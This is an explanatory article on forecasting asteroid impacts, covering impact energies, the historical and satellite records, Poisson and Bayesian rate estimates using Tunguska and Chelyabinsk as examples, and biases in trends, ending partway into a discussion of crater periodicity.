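# Estimating the probability of asteroid impacts, and what a detection survey is worth

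## Asteroid impacts and the two kinds of evidence about them

A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within 1.3 Earth-Sun distances of the Sun, according to the *Glossary* of the Center for Near Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Asteroids make up 99% of NEOs. "Near" describes the orbit, so an NEO may be far from the Earth at a particular time, as JPL's *Near-Earth Objects* explains. Collisions and the planets' gravity shifted most of the larger NEOs inward from the main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter. On 16 November 2026, the European Space Agency (ESA) listed 43,112 near-Earth asteroids and 125 near-Earth comets.

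Objects a few metres across explode in the atmosphere several times a year and do almost no harm, as the physicist Mark Boslough (2024) notes in *The threat from cosmic flotsam*. Larger objects hit far less often and do far more damage. The risk from them is hard to estimate because recorded history contains only a few damaging impacts and none of the most destructive kind. A forecaster has two kinds of evidence, the record of past impacts and the count of asteroids now in orbit.

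### Size, energy and damage

An asteroid does damage through its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so an object ten times as wide carries about a thousand times the energy at the same speed. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a review of asteroid surveys and defences, uses a density of 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre and a speed of 20 km a second. With these values, a stony sphere 50 m across has a mass of about 164,000 tonnes and an energy of 3.3 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about 8 megatons. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, 4.184 × 10¹⁵ joules.

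The Council's table lists 10 megatons for this size. For a 140 m object, the same arithmetic gives about 170 megatons, compared with 300 in the Council's table, and the Council describes its figures as very approximate. The energies in the table below are accurate to within perhaps a factor of two. The first row comes from measurements of a single event, and the others come from the Council's table.

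| Diameter | Energy (megatons) | Scale of damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 m | 0.5 | Broken windows, injuries from glass | Chelyabinsk, 2013 |
| About 50 m | 10 | Local | Tunguska, 1908 |
| 140 m | 300 | Regional | None in recorded history |
| 1 km | 100,000 | Possibly global | None in recorded history |
| 10 km | 100 million | Mass extinction | Chicxulub, 66 million years ago |

The Chelyabinsk asteroid entered the atmosphere over Russia on 15 February 2013, on a path 17 degrees from the horizontal, and released its energy most intensely about 30 km up. This was an airburst, in which an asteroid explodes in the atmosphere before reaching the ground. In *The Chelyabinsk airburst*, Brown, Assink and colleagues estimated the energy from seismic waves, infrasound (sound too low to hear), US government satellite sensors and the brightness of the fireball in video recordings. Their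 best estimates ran from 430 to 600 kilotons, and they settled on 500, give or take 100, for an object about 19 m across. The shock wave shattered thousands of windows in Chelyabinsk. Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, put the number of injured at 1,600.

Tunguska's size and energy are much less certain. The explosion, over Siberia on 30 June 1908, flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest and left no crater. Scientists did not explore the area until the 1920s, and nobody found fragments of the asteroid. Brown and colleagues estimate the explosion's energy at 3 to 15 megatons. NASA's *Tunguska Revisited* reports that modellers later ran more than 50 million combinations of asteroid and entry properties, and that the most promising candidate was a stony body 50 to 80 m across that released 10 to 30 megatons. A description of Tunguska as a 50 m, 10-megaton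 event is therefore one point in a wide range. The choice of point affects any forecast that uses Tunguska as a benchmark, because smaller asteroids hit more often.

The atmosphere also gives little protection against objects larger than about 50 m. Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Report of the Near-Earth Object Science Definition Team*, a study for NASA, treat this as the smallest size at which a non-metallic object penetrates the atmosphere, and expect relatively little direct damage from anything smaller. Metallic objects hold together better. An iron-nickel object about 40 m across formed Meteor Crater in Arizona, which is 1.2 km wide, about 50,000 years ago.

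Asteroids larger than about 1 km across may cause global damage through firestorms and a change in the climate. Nobody knows the exact threshold, and it may depend on where the object lands and in what season. The one well-studied case at 10 km is the object that made the Chicxulub crater in Mexico. It very likely caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, possibly because debris raining back down set off fires around the planet and the climate then cooled for a year or more.

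### The record of past impacts

Satellites supply the best part of this record. US government sensors detect the flashes of bright fireballs, also called bolides. CNEOS's *Fireballs* lists the date of each reported event, the energy it radiated as light and the impact energy calculated from that, often with a location, height and velocity. The data go back to 1988 and covered nearly a thousand events by 2022, according to JPL's *US Space Force Releases Decades of Bolide Data to NASA*. The list is incomplete because the government does not report every fireball.

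Chow and Brown searched these data from February 1994 to February 2024 for objects wider than about 7.5 m. They found 14, of which 13 were under 11 m and the other was Chelyabinsk. The sensors measure energy, so estimating a diameter requires assuming a density. Chow and Brown assumed 1,500 kg per cubic metre for all 14 objects, which gives Chelyabinsk a diameter of 24 m instead of 19 m.

Written history adds little evidence about impacts. Tunguska is the largest impact modern people have witnessed, and a similar explosion over an ocean a few centuries earlier could easily have gone unrecorded. Boslough writes that there is no direct evidence that an asteroid has ever killed anyone. A forecaster who averaged confirmed deaths would therefore estimate zero, which is a poor guide to a hazard that includes impacts like Chicxulub.

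The crater record goes much further back. *Impact Earth* (Osinski, Grieve and colleagues, 2022) lists 188 craters whose rocks show the marks of a shock wave, and 13 more impact sites without such marks. Erosion and the movement of the Earth's plates have destroyed or buried many others, and an airburst such as Tunguska leaves no crater. The total also depends on how thoroughly geologists have searched, which is why it rose from five more or less certain craters in a 1933 list to 116 in a 1987 list. Dividing the number of known craters by the age of the Earth therefore does not give the impact rate.

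### The count of asteroids in orbit

The other kind of evidence comes from telescopes. Astronomers find asteroids, work out their orbits, and estimate how many more their surveys have missed. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) gives 874 known asteroids larger than 1 km, with an estimated 50 still to find, and 11,373 larger than 140 m, with an estimated 14,000 still to find. Completeness, the fraction of all objects above a given size that surveys have found, was therefore about 95% at 1 km and 45% at 140 m. The great advantage of the count is that it covers these sizes, for which recorded history has no impacts. Its drawback is that converting a number of objects into a number of impacts requires knowing how often an average object of this kind hits the Earth, which astronomers calculate from the orbits.

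Size is a further difficulty. A telescope that collects visible light measures how bright an asteroid looks, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. Astronomers therefore sort asteroids by absolute magnitude (H), a standard measure of brightness that corrects for the asteroid's distance from the Earth and the Sun. It serves as a stand-in for size, and a lower H means a brighter and usually larger object. Chow and Brown convert it to a diameter D in kilometres with the formula

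D = 10^(3.1236 − 0.5 log₁₀ p − 0.2 H)

where p is the albedo, a measure of how well the surface reflects light. A drop of five in H means ten times the diameter. With H = 22 and an albedo of 0.14, the formula gives 141 m, and astronomers commonly treat H = 22 as equivalent to 140 m. The definition of a "potentially hazardous asteroid" in CNEOS's *NEO Groups* relies on this equivalence: it covers asteroids with an H of 22 or less whose orbits come within 0.05 Earth-Sun distances of the Earth's orbit.

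An asteroid's albedo is often unknown, and guessing it can cause a large error in the estimated size. At the same H of 22, a dark asteroid with an albedo of 0.05 would be 237 m across and a bright one with an albedo of 0.25 would be 106 m. If the two had the same density and speed, the dark one would hit with eleven times the energy. Across thousands of asteroids such errors partly cancel, so H is more useful for describing a population than a single asteroid.

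Fireballs provide the most evidence about small objects, and telescopes about large ones. The two kinds of evidence overlap at diameters of around 10 m, where each can be used to check the other. Occasionally, both come from the same object. On 6 October 2008 a survey telescope in Arizona detected 2008 TC3, an asteroid 2 to 5 m across, on a collision course with the Earth. It exploded over Sudan the next day, and searchers later collected 3.9 kg of fragments from the desert. *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST* (2026), a simulation of what a new wide-field sky survey will find, estimates that astronomers now discover about 1.75 such objects a year before impact.

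### From a yearly rate to a century's probability

Both kinds of evidence give estimates of the impact rate, the average number of impacts a year by objects above a stated size. The size must be stated because lowering the limit includes many more objects. A rate of r impacts a year means an average interval of 1/r years between impacts. Stokes and colleagues used a count of the asteroids to estimate a rate of about one impact in a thousand years for objects above 50 m (r = 0.001) and about one in half a million years for objects above 1 km (r = 0.000002).

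To get from a rate to a probability, forecasters usually model impacts as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. Suppose we cut a period of T years into n short slices. The chance of an impact in any one slice is about rT/n, so the chance of getting through all n slices without an impact is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the slices become shorter and more numerous, this approaches exp(−rT). The probability of at least one impact in T years is what remains:

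P(at least one impact) = 1 − exp(−rT)

Over 100 years, rT is 0.1 for objects above 50 m, so the probability of at least one impact is 1 − exp(−0.1) = 0.095, or 9.5%. For objects above 1 km, rT is 0.0002 and the probability is 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

Multiplying the yearly rate by 100 gives 10% for the 50 m case, which is close to the correct probability. The product rT is the average number of impacts, so it counts a century with two impacts twice. The approximation is good only while rT is small. Over a thousand years it gives 100%, when the correct figure is 63%, and over two thousand years it gives 200%.

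The same model gives the probability of exactly k impacts as exp(−rT)(rT)^k / k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (and 0! is 1). With rT at 0.1, the chance of exactly one impact in the century is 9.0%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%. Chow and Brown found 14 fireballs in thirty years, or 0.467 a year. If that is the true rate, the chance of at least one such impact is 37% in a given year and 99% in a decade.

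In a Poisson process, the chance of an impact doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened, so the Earth is never "overdue" for one. If the average interval between impacts is a thousand years and the last 900 have passed without one, the chance for the next century is still 9.5%.

A Poisson model assumes that impacts occur at a constant rate and independently of one another, and both assumptions can fail. The Moon's craters show that the rate was much higher early in the history of the solar system, though a change that slow hardly matters over a few centuries. The impacts of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 were not independent. The comet broke up near Jupiter in 1992, and at least 21 of its pieces hit the planet in July 1994. Counting those pieces as 21 independent events would have greatly inflated the estimated impact rate for Jupiter.

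### The forecaster's three questions

A forecast meant to guide spending has to cover how likely an impact is, how much harm it would do, and whether paying to learn more would change what we do. The probability alone is not enough. The 50 m impact in the example above is 500 times as likely as the 1 km impact, but it could still be the smaller worry, depending on how many people each would kill and how much each would destroy.

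A survey improves our knowledge of asteroids' paths but does not change them. Leaving aside small disturbances to its orbit, a given asteroid either will or will not hit the Earth in the next century, and the probability expresses our ignorance of which. The National Research Council compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing a street, which has no effect on the cars but is indispensable for deciding when to step out. For asteroids, the decision might be to send a spacecraft to knock the object off course, which needs long warning, or to evacuate the area where a smaller one will fall. If no discovery could lead to any such action, a survey would still have scientific interest, but it would not reduce the expected loss.

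## Estimating an impact rate from few or no recorded events

The Poisson formula turns an impact rate into a probability, but the rate is uncertain. The obvious estimate is the number of recorded events divided by the number of years. For damaging impacts, this estimate is based on one event or none, and with none it gives a rate of zero, which is not credible. *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies* (Semkow, 2023) examines the case of a detector that registers no counts, finds no acceptable solution in classical statistics, and turns to Bayesian methods.

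A Bayesian forecaster first defines the event, fixes the period in which people would have recorded one, and counts the recorded events. The forecaster then chooses a prior, the probability distribution for the rate before considering the record. Combining the prior with the count gives the posterior, the updated distribution. The forecaster reports an interval as well as a single figure, because with so few events a wide range of rates is plausible.

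### The gamma-Poisson update

Suppose the record holds k events in T years. If the true rate is r, the Poisson probability of that count is exp(−rT)(rT)^k / k!, which varies with r in proportion to r^k exp(−rT). The convenient prior here is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

r^(a − 1) exp(−br)

The forecaster chooses a and b. The mean of this distribution is a/b, and its standard deviation is the mean divided by √a, so a larger a expresses more confidence. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data:

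r^(a − 1) exp(−br) × r^k exp(−rT) = r^(a + k − 1) exp(−(b + T)r)

This is another gamma distribution, with A = a + k in place of a and B = b + T in place of b. The prior has the same effect as an earlier record of a events in b years, and the posterior mean is (a + k)/(b + T).

The interval can be found with standard tables or a spreadsheet, because 2Br follows a chi-square distribution with 2A degrees of freedom. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) uses this relation to compare several priors.

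A forecast also needs the chance of an event in the next t years. For a known rate, the chance of no event is exp(−rt). Averaging this over the posterior multiplies exp(−rt) by exp(−Br), which changes B to B + t inside the integral, and the result is

P(no event in t years) = (B/(B + t))^A

### The Jeffreys prior

A forecaster with no other information still has to choose a and b. They could use a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely (a = 1, b = 0). However, a prior that is uniform for the rate is not uniform for the average interval between impacts, 1/r. Two such forecasters would therefore reach different answers from the same record if one used a uniform prior for the rate and the other used a uniform prior for the interval.

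Harold Jeffreys's rule avoids this by making the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish between neighbouring values of the unknown quantity. For a Poisson count over T years, the Fisher information is T/r, so the prior is proportional to 1/√r, which means a = ½ and b = 0. Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains the rule through a change of scale. The spread of a Poisson count grows with the square root of its mean, so the square root of the count has nearly the same spread whatever the mean. The Jeffreys prior is uniform on that square-root scale. Atwood describes it as equivalent to half an event observed in zero time.

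Another candidate is a prior proportional to 1/r (a = 0, b = 0). It fails when the record is empty, because the posterior then has infinite area and gives no probabilities. The statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2014) gives this as its reason for preferring the Jeffreys prior.

Astronomers who count meteors have the same problem on a shorter timescale. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (Barentsen, Arlt and Fröhlich, 2011) compares the three priors. After n meteors in an observing time T, the posterior mean rate is (n + 1)/T with the uniform prior, n/T with the 1/r prior and (n + ½)/T with the Jeffreys prior. Barentsen and colleagues recommended the Jeffreys prior, partly because the uniform prior is likely to overestimate the rate and the 1/r prior to underestimate it.

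They also warned against adding the half to each observing period and then averaging. For Tunguska, splitting the 118 years into single years and adding half an event to each would give 60 events instead of 1.5, or about one every two years.

### Tunguska as one event in 118 years

From 1908 to 2026 there was one known event of Tunguska's size, so k = 1 and T = 118. With the Jeffreys prior, A = 1.5 and B = 118. The posterior mean is 1.5/118 = 0.0127 a year, or one in 79 years, and the 95% interval runs from one in 25 years to one in 1,100 years. The chance of at least one such impact in the next century is

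1 − (118/218)^1.5 = 0.60

Putting the mean rate into the Poisson formula instead would give 72%, which is too high because it ignores the uncertainty about the rate. A rate well below the mean lowers the probability of an impact during the century by more than a rate equally far above the mean raises it, because the probability cannot exceed 100%.

The phrase "one in 79 years" also needs care, since it is the reciprocal of the average rate. The average interval under the same posterior is longer, at 236 years, because very low rates correspond to very long intervals. The median rate is one in 100 years. With so little data, these summaries of a single posterior differ by up to a factor of three.

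The forecaster may also know roughly how many asteroids of this size cross the Earth's path. SpaceNews reported that Alan Harris of the Space Science Institute estimated about half a million objects in the Tunguska size range, and hence about one impact in a thousand years, with an uncertainty of about a factor of three. A prior equivalent to having observed 4 impacts in 4,800 years is similar to this estimate. Its mean is one impact in 1,200 years, and its 95% interval runs from one in 550 to one in 4,400.

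Adding Tunguska gives A = 5 and B = 4,918. The posterior mean is one in about 980 years, with a 95% interval from one in 480 to one in 3,000. The chance for the next century is

1 − (4,918/5,018)^5 = 0.096

The same event in the same 118 years thus gives a probability for the century of 60% with the Jeffreys prior and 9.6% with the informed prior. The Jeffreys result depends almost entirely on that one explosion. The informed prior supplies 98% of the years in its calculation, and Tunguska raises the probability only from 7.9% to 9.6%.

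A forecaster who relies on an informed prior should check that the record does not contradict it. Under this prior, the chance of at least one Tunguska in 118 years was 9.3%, so the event was somewhat unlikely but not a reason to discard the prior. A weaker prior is also worth trying. One equivalent to only 1 event in 1,200 years has the same mean but counts for a quarter as much, and it puts the century's probability at 14%, still far from 60%. The prior must come from evidence other than Tunguska, since otherwise the event would count twice.

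### When the record begins and what it covers

The 118 years above begin with Tunguska. If the forecaster chose 1908 because the explosion happened then, the record was certain to contain an event whatever the rate, so Tunguska is no evidence about the rate. Then only the years after it are informative, and they contain no further event of this size.

The correct count is then k = 0 in 118 years. With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior mean rate drops from one in 79 years to one in 236 years, and the century's probability drops from 60% to 26%. With the informed prior, the probability drops only from 9.6% to 7.7%. The 60% figure is therefore valid only for someone who had an independent reason to start the record at about that date.

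A better window starts when people became able to notice such an explosion. *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* reports that weather barographs in England recorded the air waves from Tunguska, so the window could start when enough such instruments were running. If a forecaster judged this to be 1850, the record would hold one event in 176 years, because the empty years before 1908 count as much as those after it. The Jeffreys prior would then give a mean rate of one event per 117 years and a 49% chance of at least one in the next century.

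An impact recorded by an instrument can still go uncounted if nobody recognises what caused the trace, which is most likely for an explosion over an empty ocean. Forecasters can correct for incomplete coverage by using a shorter effective period. If observers could have detected an impact over only half the Earth for 60 years, and over all of it for the next 58, the effective period is 30 + 58 = 88 years. Barentsen and colleagues show that this kind of correction fits directly into the gamma-Poisson update, with the effective period in place of T. For one event in 88 effective years, the Jeffreys mean is one impact in 59 years. The correction works only if the forecaster can estimate the coverage.

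Oral tradition goes back much further but covers only a small area. *Australian Aboriginal Geomythology* (2010) estimated that, of 300 evenly spread language groups, five would have witnessed a one-megaton impact in Australia in 40,000 years, and only one in the last 10,000. Treating those traditions as a 40,000-year record of the whole continent would badly underestimate the impact rate.

### No impacts above 1 km in 5,000 years

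Written history covers about 5,000 years and contains no impact by an object larger than 1 km. If we generously assume that people would have recorded such an impact anywhere on Earth throughout that time, the absence of any record limits how high the rate could plausibly be.

The chance of an empty record is exp(−rT). The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, so exp(−rT) = 0.05 and rT = 2.996. The bound is therefore very nearly 3/T, which is known as the rule of three. Doctors use the same rule for complications that have not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the maximum risk as 3/n after n patients without a complication, for n above 30.

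The bound for 5,000 years is 3/5,000 per year, or about one impact in 1,700 years. Stokes and colleagues' count of the asteroids gives one in 500,000 years, and the National Research Council gives one in 700,000. The bound is 300 to 420 times these rates.

Five thousand years without a recorded impact does little to narrow down the rate, because such a record is likely under very different rates. At one impact per 500,000 years, the chance of seeing none in 5,000 years is 99%. At ten times that rate, it is still 90%. Lowering the upper bound to one per 500,000 years would require 1.5 million years of observation without an impact.

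Using a best estimate instead of the bound does not solve the problem. The Jeffreys posterior mean is 0.5/5,000, or one impact in 10,000 years, which implies a 1% chance in the next century, whereas the count implies 0.02%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) proposes an estimate of 2/(5n) after n trials without an event, derived by minimising the largest expected error. Treating each year as a trial gives one impact in 12,500 years. Both estimates are a constant divided by the length of the record, so a record half as long would double them even if the asteroids were the same.

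An informed prior gives a very different result. For example, a prior equivalent to observing 4 events in 2 million years has a mean rate of one per 500,000 years. Adding 5,000 years without an event changes this to 4 events in 2,005,000 years, which lowers the mean rate by about 0.25%.

The rule of three is still useful for excluding very high rates, but it is easy to misuse. One mistake is to compare a bound with an estimate. The bound for 1 km objects is one impact in 1,700 years and the estimate for 50 m objects is one in 1,000 years, so someone who compared them would conclude that the larger impact is more than half as likely as the smaller one. On Stokes and colleagues' figures it is 500 times less likely. It is also a mistake to read the 3 as an upper limit on the number of events in a future sample, as Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants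 and Extensions*. With a uniform prior and no recorded events, the chance of more than three events in an equally long future period is 1/16, or 6%, which is above the intended 5%.

The bound also assumes that when the record ends does not depend on when events occur. Decision Science News simulated a tester who stops halfway to the first defective item. Almost all of the resulting upper bounds were above the true defect rate, whereas a 95% bound should fall below it about one time in twenty. An analyst who cuts a record short to keep it free of events will get upper bounds that are much too high.

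### The case for and against uninformative priors

Statisticians disagree about whether priors such as the uniform and the Jeffreys are suitable for rare events. In favour of these priors, Atwood notes that people with various agendas will challenge a risk assessment, and that a prior with no apparent opinion in it gives them less to attack. An asteroid forecast that supports a request for money can be challenged in the same way.

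*Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* notes that, over many uses, Jeffreys intervals contain the true rate about as often as they should, and that some investigators may take this as support for the prior. Barentsen and colleagues ignore past data because meteor showers vary so much that last year's rate may be a poor guide to this year's. This reason is weaker for large asteroids, whose numbers change little over a few centuries.

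The main objection is that there are several uninformative priors, and they give different results when data are scarce. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate this with a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The 95% upper bound on the risk ranged from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which symmetric "uninformative" prior they chose. With a prior centred on the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, the bound was 0.11%.

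Tuyl and colleagues defend the uniform prior and find that it is one of only two common uninformative priors that agree with the rule of three. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* also recommends it as a practical choice for physicists, and reports that the upper bound is insensitive to the exact prior as long as the prior is compatible with what the detector could observe. That condition suits an experiment whose designers hoped to see something, but not a 5,000-year record of 1 km impacts, in which nobody who knew the asteroid count would expect to find any.

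Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, describe how Jeffreys changed his view of priors. In 1931 he held that a given set of data justifies only one probability for a proposition. Later he treated the choice of prior as a convention that scientists could settle by international agreement, as they do units of measurement. They conclude that his rules are reasonable for large samples, but that it is dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small. The choice between the three priors changes the estimated rate by at most 7% for the 14 large fireballs in thirty years of satellite data, but by a factor of two for Tunguska.

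Atwood proposes a compromise for forecasters who have a rough idea of the rate but little confidence in it. They keep the Jeffreys value of a = ½ and choose b to give the prior a realistic mean. For a mean of one event in 1,200 years, b is 600, and the prior counts as much as having observed half an event in 600 years. The table shows what each prior implies when Tunguska is counted as one event in 118 years.

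| Prior | Worth | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Chance in next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/r | 0 events in 0 years | One in 118 years | One in 32 to one in 4,700 | 46% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 events in 0 years | One in 79 years | One in 25 to one in 1,100 | 60% |
| Uniform | 1 event in 0 years | One in 59 years | One in 21 to one in 490 | 71% |
| Atwood's compromise | 0.5 events in 600 years | One in 480 years | One in 150 to one in 6,700 | 18% |
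| Informed | 4 events in 4,800 years | One in 980 years | One in 480 to one in 3,000 | 9.6% |

Even the weak information in Atwood's compromise prior cuts the probability of an impact in the century from 60% to 18%. The effect is larger for 1 km objects. After 5,000 years with no recorded impact, a compromise prior with a mean of one impact in 500,000 years gives a posterior mean of one in 510,000 years, while the plain Jeffreys prior gives one in 10,000.

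Winkler and colleagues argue that a forecaster should be candid rather than conservative, because a rate deliberately set high for caution can mislead in later calculations. In their example, the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, on a test that had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gave a high estimate of the test's false-positive rate, which made the disorder seem less likely. It put her chance of having the disorder at only 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using a prior that drew on expert knowledge of the test.

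Uninformative priors are hard to justify as the basis of an asteroid forecast, because astronomers already know something about impact rates. A uniform prior, for example, gives as much weight to a rate between 10 and 11 Tunguska-scale impacts a year as to a rate between zero and one. The Jeffreys calculation is still worth doing, because it shows how little we can infer from the historical record without telescope observations.

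### Choosing the class of event

All these calculations assume we know what counts as "an event like Tunguska". Published intervals for such events range from less than a century to two thousand years, and much of the disagreement is about the size of the object. *The impact hazard from small asteroids* collects estimates from 88 to 366 years. Boslough gives about 500 years. *New Look at 111-Year-Old Asteroid Hit Provides Clues to Future Impacts* reports about a thousand years for the 50 to 80 m object that NASA's modellers favoured. NASA attributes the shorter intervals in earlier work partly to smaller estimates of the object's size.

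The average interval between impacts rises steeply with the size of the object. The National Research Council puts it at about 200 years for 25 m objects and 2,000 years for 50 m objects. For an event like Tunguska, the Council gives about 2,000 years if the explosion released 10 to 20 megatons, but only a few hundred if it released 3 to 5. The lower energy is possible because an airburst carries momentum downwards, so it may flatten more forest than a stationary explosion of the same energy.

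For the same explosion and the same record, the informed calculation's forecast depends on the prior. A prior worth 4 events in 8,000 years (one per 2,000 years) gives a 6% chance of another such impact in the next century, while a prior worth 4 events in 1,200 years (one per 300 years) gives a 31% chance.

Defining the class as "at least as large as Tunguska" brings back the problem of the starting date, because every record has a largest event and a threshold set at that event guarantees a count of one. A forecaster should set the threshold beforehand, for example at the energy that would destroy a city centre. The count may still be uncertain. If the threshold is 10 megatons, Tunguska may or may not qualify, because Brown and colleagues' range is 3 to 15 megatons. Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability of a qualifying impact in the next century is 60% if Tunguska counts and 26% if it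 does not.

Doubtful events raise the same difficulty. *The impact hazard from small asteroids* cites reports of Tunguska-like events in South America in 1930 and 1935 to support a rate of one per century. Don Yeomans, who managed NASA's Near-Earth Object Office, told Spaceflight Now that Tunguska was the only large meteoroid entry in the modern era with first-hand accounts. Counting all three events would raise the Jeffreys forecast from 60% to 88%, and the informed one from 9.6% to 13%.

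A forecaster can also define the class by damage instead of size. In *Probabilistic Characterization of Tunguska-scale Asteroid Airbursts and Impact Frequencies*, Wheeler and Mathias (2019) used the 50 million simulations behind NASA's size estimate and found that Tunguska-scale damage is more likely to come from the larger objects in the plausible range. Smaller objects hit more often, but most do too little damage. They also found that accounting for the variety of asteroids gives a higher expected frequency of Tunguska-scale impacts than assuming every asteroid has average properties. A class defined by damage is more relevant to forecasting losses, but it requires a model of how asteroids break up.

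Dividing a class too finely also inflates the estimated rate when the record is empty. Suppose a forecaster splits objects above 1 km into five size bands, applies the rule of three to each and adds the results. The total is 15/5,000, or one impact in 333 years, five times the bound for the undivided class. Quigley and colleagues warn that combining upper bounds in this way makes the estimate more pessimistic. The Jeffreys prior causes a similar problem because it adds half an event to each band, which raises the combined mean from one impact in 10,000 years to one in 2,000. Forecasters can avoid this by estimating the rate for the whole class first, then dividing it among the bands according to how common each size is.

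## Testing whether a trend or a past average can be trusted

The gamma-Poisson update needs only a count of events and a length of time, but the rate will be misleading if the count is not a fair sample of what happened. A longer record doesn't necessarily help. Counts can rise because telescopes improved, and an average over millions of years can be too low because erosion removed the evidence.

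Checking five things catches most of these errors: whether detection changed, whether the period was chosen after a striking event had occurred, whether part of the record has eroded or been misdated, whether anyone could have observed a different outcome, and whether the forecast extends a line fitted to common events out to rare ones.

### Changes in detection

ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids. This total rises every month because it is cumulative, so its growth doesn't mean the danger is growing. The number of new discoveries can fall, as it did in 2026, when astronomers found 2,698 near-Earth objects between January and the end of November, a few hundred (roughly a tenth) fewer than the year before.

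Neither the earlier growth in discoveries nor the fall of a tenth in 2026 shows a change in the threat, because the asteroid population hardly changes in a year. The number of discoveries depends on how many telescopes are searching and how faint an object they can detect. It also depends on the weather and the brightness of the night sky, which is why Stokes and colleagues included both in their simulations of surveys.

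ESA's risk list is even easier to misread. It includes every known object with a calculated impact probability above zero. In December 2026 it had 2,221 objects, about 5% of those known. Many are added soon after discovery and removed once astronomers have observed them for longer. The asteroid 2026 WM3 was added at the end of November because of a possible impact in 2045, and its impact probability was already falling before the month ended. A better survey would probably lengthen the list for a while, even as it reduced the number of undiscovered asteroids.

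Fireball counts also depend on how much of the Earth the sensors cover. Brown and colleagues counted 58 fireballs above 1 kiloton in about 20 years, with sensors that covered an average of 80% of the globe. Correcting for coverage by shortening the effective period, as in the previous section, raises the rate from 2.9 to 3.6 a year. Brown and colleagues call this correction approximate. If coverage had grown from 60% to 100% over the period, the yearly count would have risen by two-thirds with no change in the impact rate.

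An analyst can check for this problem by dividing each year's count by the fraction of events that the instruments of that year could have detected. If that fraction is unknown, the analyst can count only events large enough for even the oldest instruments to detect. A trend that disappears in this subset probably came from the instruments. The check matters most when the detected fraction is small. In 2013, according to Brown and colleagues, astronomers had found about 500 of an estimated 20 million near-Earth asteroids 10 to 20 m across, so the known number could grow a thousandfold without any change in the real one.

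### Periods chosen after a striking event

After the Chelyabinsk explosion of February 2013, some scientists argued that such impacts were more frequent than astronomers had thought. Brown and colleagues compared the rate of fireballs from 1994 to mid-2013 with the impact rate calculated from telescope surveys. The two rates agreed for objects less than 5 m across, but for objects of 15 to 30 m the fireballs implied a rate about ten times higher.

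Leonard David reported for Space.com that Boslough, who worked on the study, made a similar case at a conference that year. Boslough cited Chelyabinsk, Tunguska and a 1963 explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, off South Africa, which infrasound sensors detected but apparently nobody saw.

Brown and colleagues calculated how likely each explosion would be if the telescope-based rate were correct. There was a 13% chance of at least one explosion as large as Chelyabinsk in a random 20-year period. The 1963 explosion had about a 3% chance of occurring during a 14-year infrasound survey, and Tunguska had a 2% to 10% chance of occurring in a century.

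The 13% figure corresponds to a rate of one impact in 144 years, since 1 − exp(−20/144) = 0.13. Suppose this is the true rate and many analysts each watch the sky for a different 20 years. Most see no such impact and have no reason to write about one. The 13% who do see one divide it by 20 years and get a rate seven times too high. A study prompted by an explosion resembles those from this second group. The period in Brown and colleagues' study began when good sensor data became available, which was unrelated to Chelyabinsk, but it ended a few months after the explosion there.

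The product of the three chances, between one in 2,600 and one in 13,000, exaggerates how surprising the results are, since even three unremarkable results with a 50% chance each would multiply to one in eight. Fisher's method corrects for this by calculating how often three independent results would have a product at least as small, which is between 0.4% and 1.5% of the time. This is still low, but it assumes that the three periods were independent and that nobody chose them with the explosions in mind. The century used for Tunguska overlaps the other two periods.

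Data collected after the claim provide a fairer test. The satellite data that Chow and Brown searched contain no other fireball as large as Chelyabinsk between February 2013 and February 2024. The chance of 11 years without one is 93% at the telescope-based rate and 47% at ten times that rate. This favours the lower rate by two to one, which is weak evidence. Over the full 30 years of data, the chance of at least one fireball that large is 19% at the telescope-based rate, so the explosion looks less surprising than it did in 2013.

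Brown and colleagues had other reasons for suspecting a higher rate. They fitted a line that puts the yearly number of impacts of at least E kilotons at 3.31 × E^(−0.68), or about one impact of at least 500 kilotons every 21 years. Leaving out Chelyabinsk and the other largest fireballs hardly changed the slope. They also noted that the Chelyabinsk asteroid may be a recent fragment of a larger one, and that such break-ups could make small asteroids unusually common for a time. But they warned that single large events were responsible for the high rate at these sizes. Chelyabinsk was a good reason to re-examine the rate of small impacts but poor evidence that the rate was ten times higher.

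### Eroded and misdated craters

Craters give a much longer record, but old ones are scarce and often hard to date. Since the 1980s, several studies have reported that craters form in a regular cycle, with proposed periods between 13 and 50 million years. Some suggest that the Sun's repeated crossings of the plane of the Galaxy disturb the Oort cloud, a distant reservoir of comets, and send more comets towards the Earth. If impacts did follow such a cycle, a long-run average would be too high at some points in the cycle and too low at others.

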